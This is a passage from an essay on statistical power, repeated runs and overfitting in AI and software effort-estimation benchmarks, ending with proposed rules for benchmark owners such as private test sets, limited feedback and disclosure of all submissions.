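| Make an observed 4-point lead just significant | 480 |
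| Have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point lead | 970 |
| The same, corrected for ten variants fixed in advance | 1,650 |
| The same, with only the totals and no correction | 1,970 |

With 200 questions, the chance of detecting a true 4-point lead is only about 25%. An observed lead has to be at least 6.2 points to be significant, so every study that detects the 4-point lead will overestimate it.

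The formula also works for effort data. One analogy method's errors on Desharnais averaged 2,265 person-hours, with a standard deviation of 2,664. Suppose a new method has a true average error 10% lower, its errors vary as much, and the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.7. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 650 projects, which is more than any of the six public datasets described at the start contains. With the same correlation, an improvement has to be at least about 20% to be significant on 77 projects. The correlation is again a guess, but even a more favourable one of 0.9 would require over 200 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the 10% improvement.

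Researchers who use repeated random splits can't treat the results as independent and need a test such as the corrected resampled t-test. Many honest comparisons on these datasets will therefore end without a winner. Unless journals accept papers that report no winner, researchers will have a reason to keep searching until something looks significant.

### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This adds noise to a single-run score, and averaging several runs reduces it:

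variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Here K is the number of runs. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

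In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduced the smallest difference a comparison could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. This large improvement requires ten times as many answers from each model.

Whether to add more runs or more questions depends on whether results vary more between runs of the same question or between questions. NIST analysed 22 AI models with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Some of those AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question but varied less from question to question. Extra runs should therefore help more with the logic problems, and extra questions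 with the table problems.

Turning down the randomness in a model's answers does not replace repeated runs. A model that gets one true/false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may then always get the first right and the second wrong. The runs will agree, but the score may be no more precise, and it describes the model at a setting that people may not use.

Repeated runs also measure reliability, which an average can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

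Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to automate a task without checking every answer. Its precision depends on the number of families, which is 136, rather than the 544 prompts, so the standard error for a model that scores 86% is about 3 points.

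The exam also shows why authors should state which population of questions their results apply to. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The filter may also have disadvantaged those five models and closely related ones, because it selected for their particular weaknesses.

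### Confirmation on new data

An author can correct for the number of variants tried in one study, but not for everything other researchers have tried on Desharnais since the 1980s, because nobody can count it. The only way to find out whether a method still works is to test it on new projects.

An effort researcher could get new projects from a company that hasn't shared its records before, or from recent additions to the ISBSG collection. A stronger test would be to publish predictions for projects still in progress and wait for them to finish. Nobody could then have tuned the method to the results, and no language model could have seen them in training. This test could take a year or more, and 20 projects would reveal a complete failure but not a modest loss of accuracy. If errors varied as much as they did on Desharnais, the standard error with 20 projects would be about 600 person-hours,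 or 26% of the average error.

Researchers should finalize the method before this test, run the test once, and publish the result whatever it is. If they change the method after a disappointing score and test it again on the same projects, they are using those projects as tuning data.

### Rules for benchmark owners

A benchmark's owner can do more to prevent overfitting than any single author can, because the owner controls who sees the answers and scores. Four rules would address most of the problems.

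Keeping the test set private limits contamination and prevents developers from studying individual answers. NIST began a programme for this in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), it tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists each score with its 95% interval, the submission date and the version of the test set. A private file is not enough if the owner sends the questions to a commercial model over the internet, because the model's developer could record them.

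Organizers can reduce adaptive overfitting by limiting queries and feedback. On 200 questions, a score given to the nearest half point reveals the exact number of correct answers. Rounding it to the nearest 5 points, or using the Ladder to publish only clear new records, gives developers much less to tune against. The reusable holdout serves the same purpose but needs far more cases. All these limits also make feedback slower and less informative for honest developers.

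Benchmark questions can be replaced on a fixed schedule. Dehghani and colleagues describe how a benchmark's creators or others often propose a new version once progress has stalled or the task looks solved. By then, years of scores may already be inflated. A fixed schedule avoids the wait but makes scores harder to compare over time, because two separate sets of 200 questions can easily differ by several points in difficulty. Replacing a quarter of the questions each year would keep 150 for comparison with the year before, though those 150 would gradually become less useful as a test.

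Publishing every submission lets readers see when a company submitted 27 versions and promoted one, so they can allow for selection bias. This has to cover private tests too, or companies will use those to search for the best version.

The last rule may conflict with limiting feedback, because developers could use a full list of scores for tuning. To avoid this, the owner can publish the number of submissions immediately and the detailed scores only when the questions are retired. The questions and answers can become public then too.

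### Objections to private tests

The most serious objection to a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check its questions. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read them, and a private benchmark could keep similar faults for years. Owners can release a sample, as Kelly and colleagues did with about 20% of their prompts, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest in confidence. The reviewers matter more, because a sample shows what the questions are like but can't reveal a wrong answer in the hidden part.

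The cost of replacing test questions is a harder objection to answer. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts, and note that over 60 mathematicians helped create the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath. Few owners could afford to replace such questions every year. They could still use a private set for longer by allowing fewer submissions, and the retired questions would remain useful for training and practice.

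People also have to trust the owner. An owner that sells models could give its own developers an advantage, and one that doesn't could still favour some companies, as critics of Chatbot Arena alleged. Before testing starts, the owner can publish the rules and a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions. People can later use the fingerprint to check whether the questions were changed, but not whether they were leaked. A public body such as NIST has less reason to favour one company, but participation in its programme is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can stay away.

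For effort prediction, ISBSG could hold back projects it has not yet released and score other people's methods on them. If prediction errors varied as much on these projects as on Desharnais, detecting a 10% improvement would take 650 projects, about 5% of ISBSG's collection. Subscribers would have to wait longer for those records, and ISBSG would have to persuade contributors that the arrangement was worth it.
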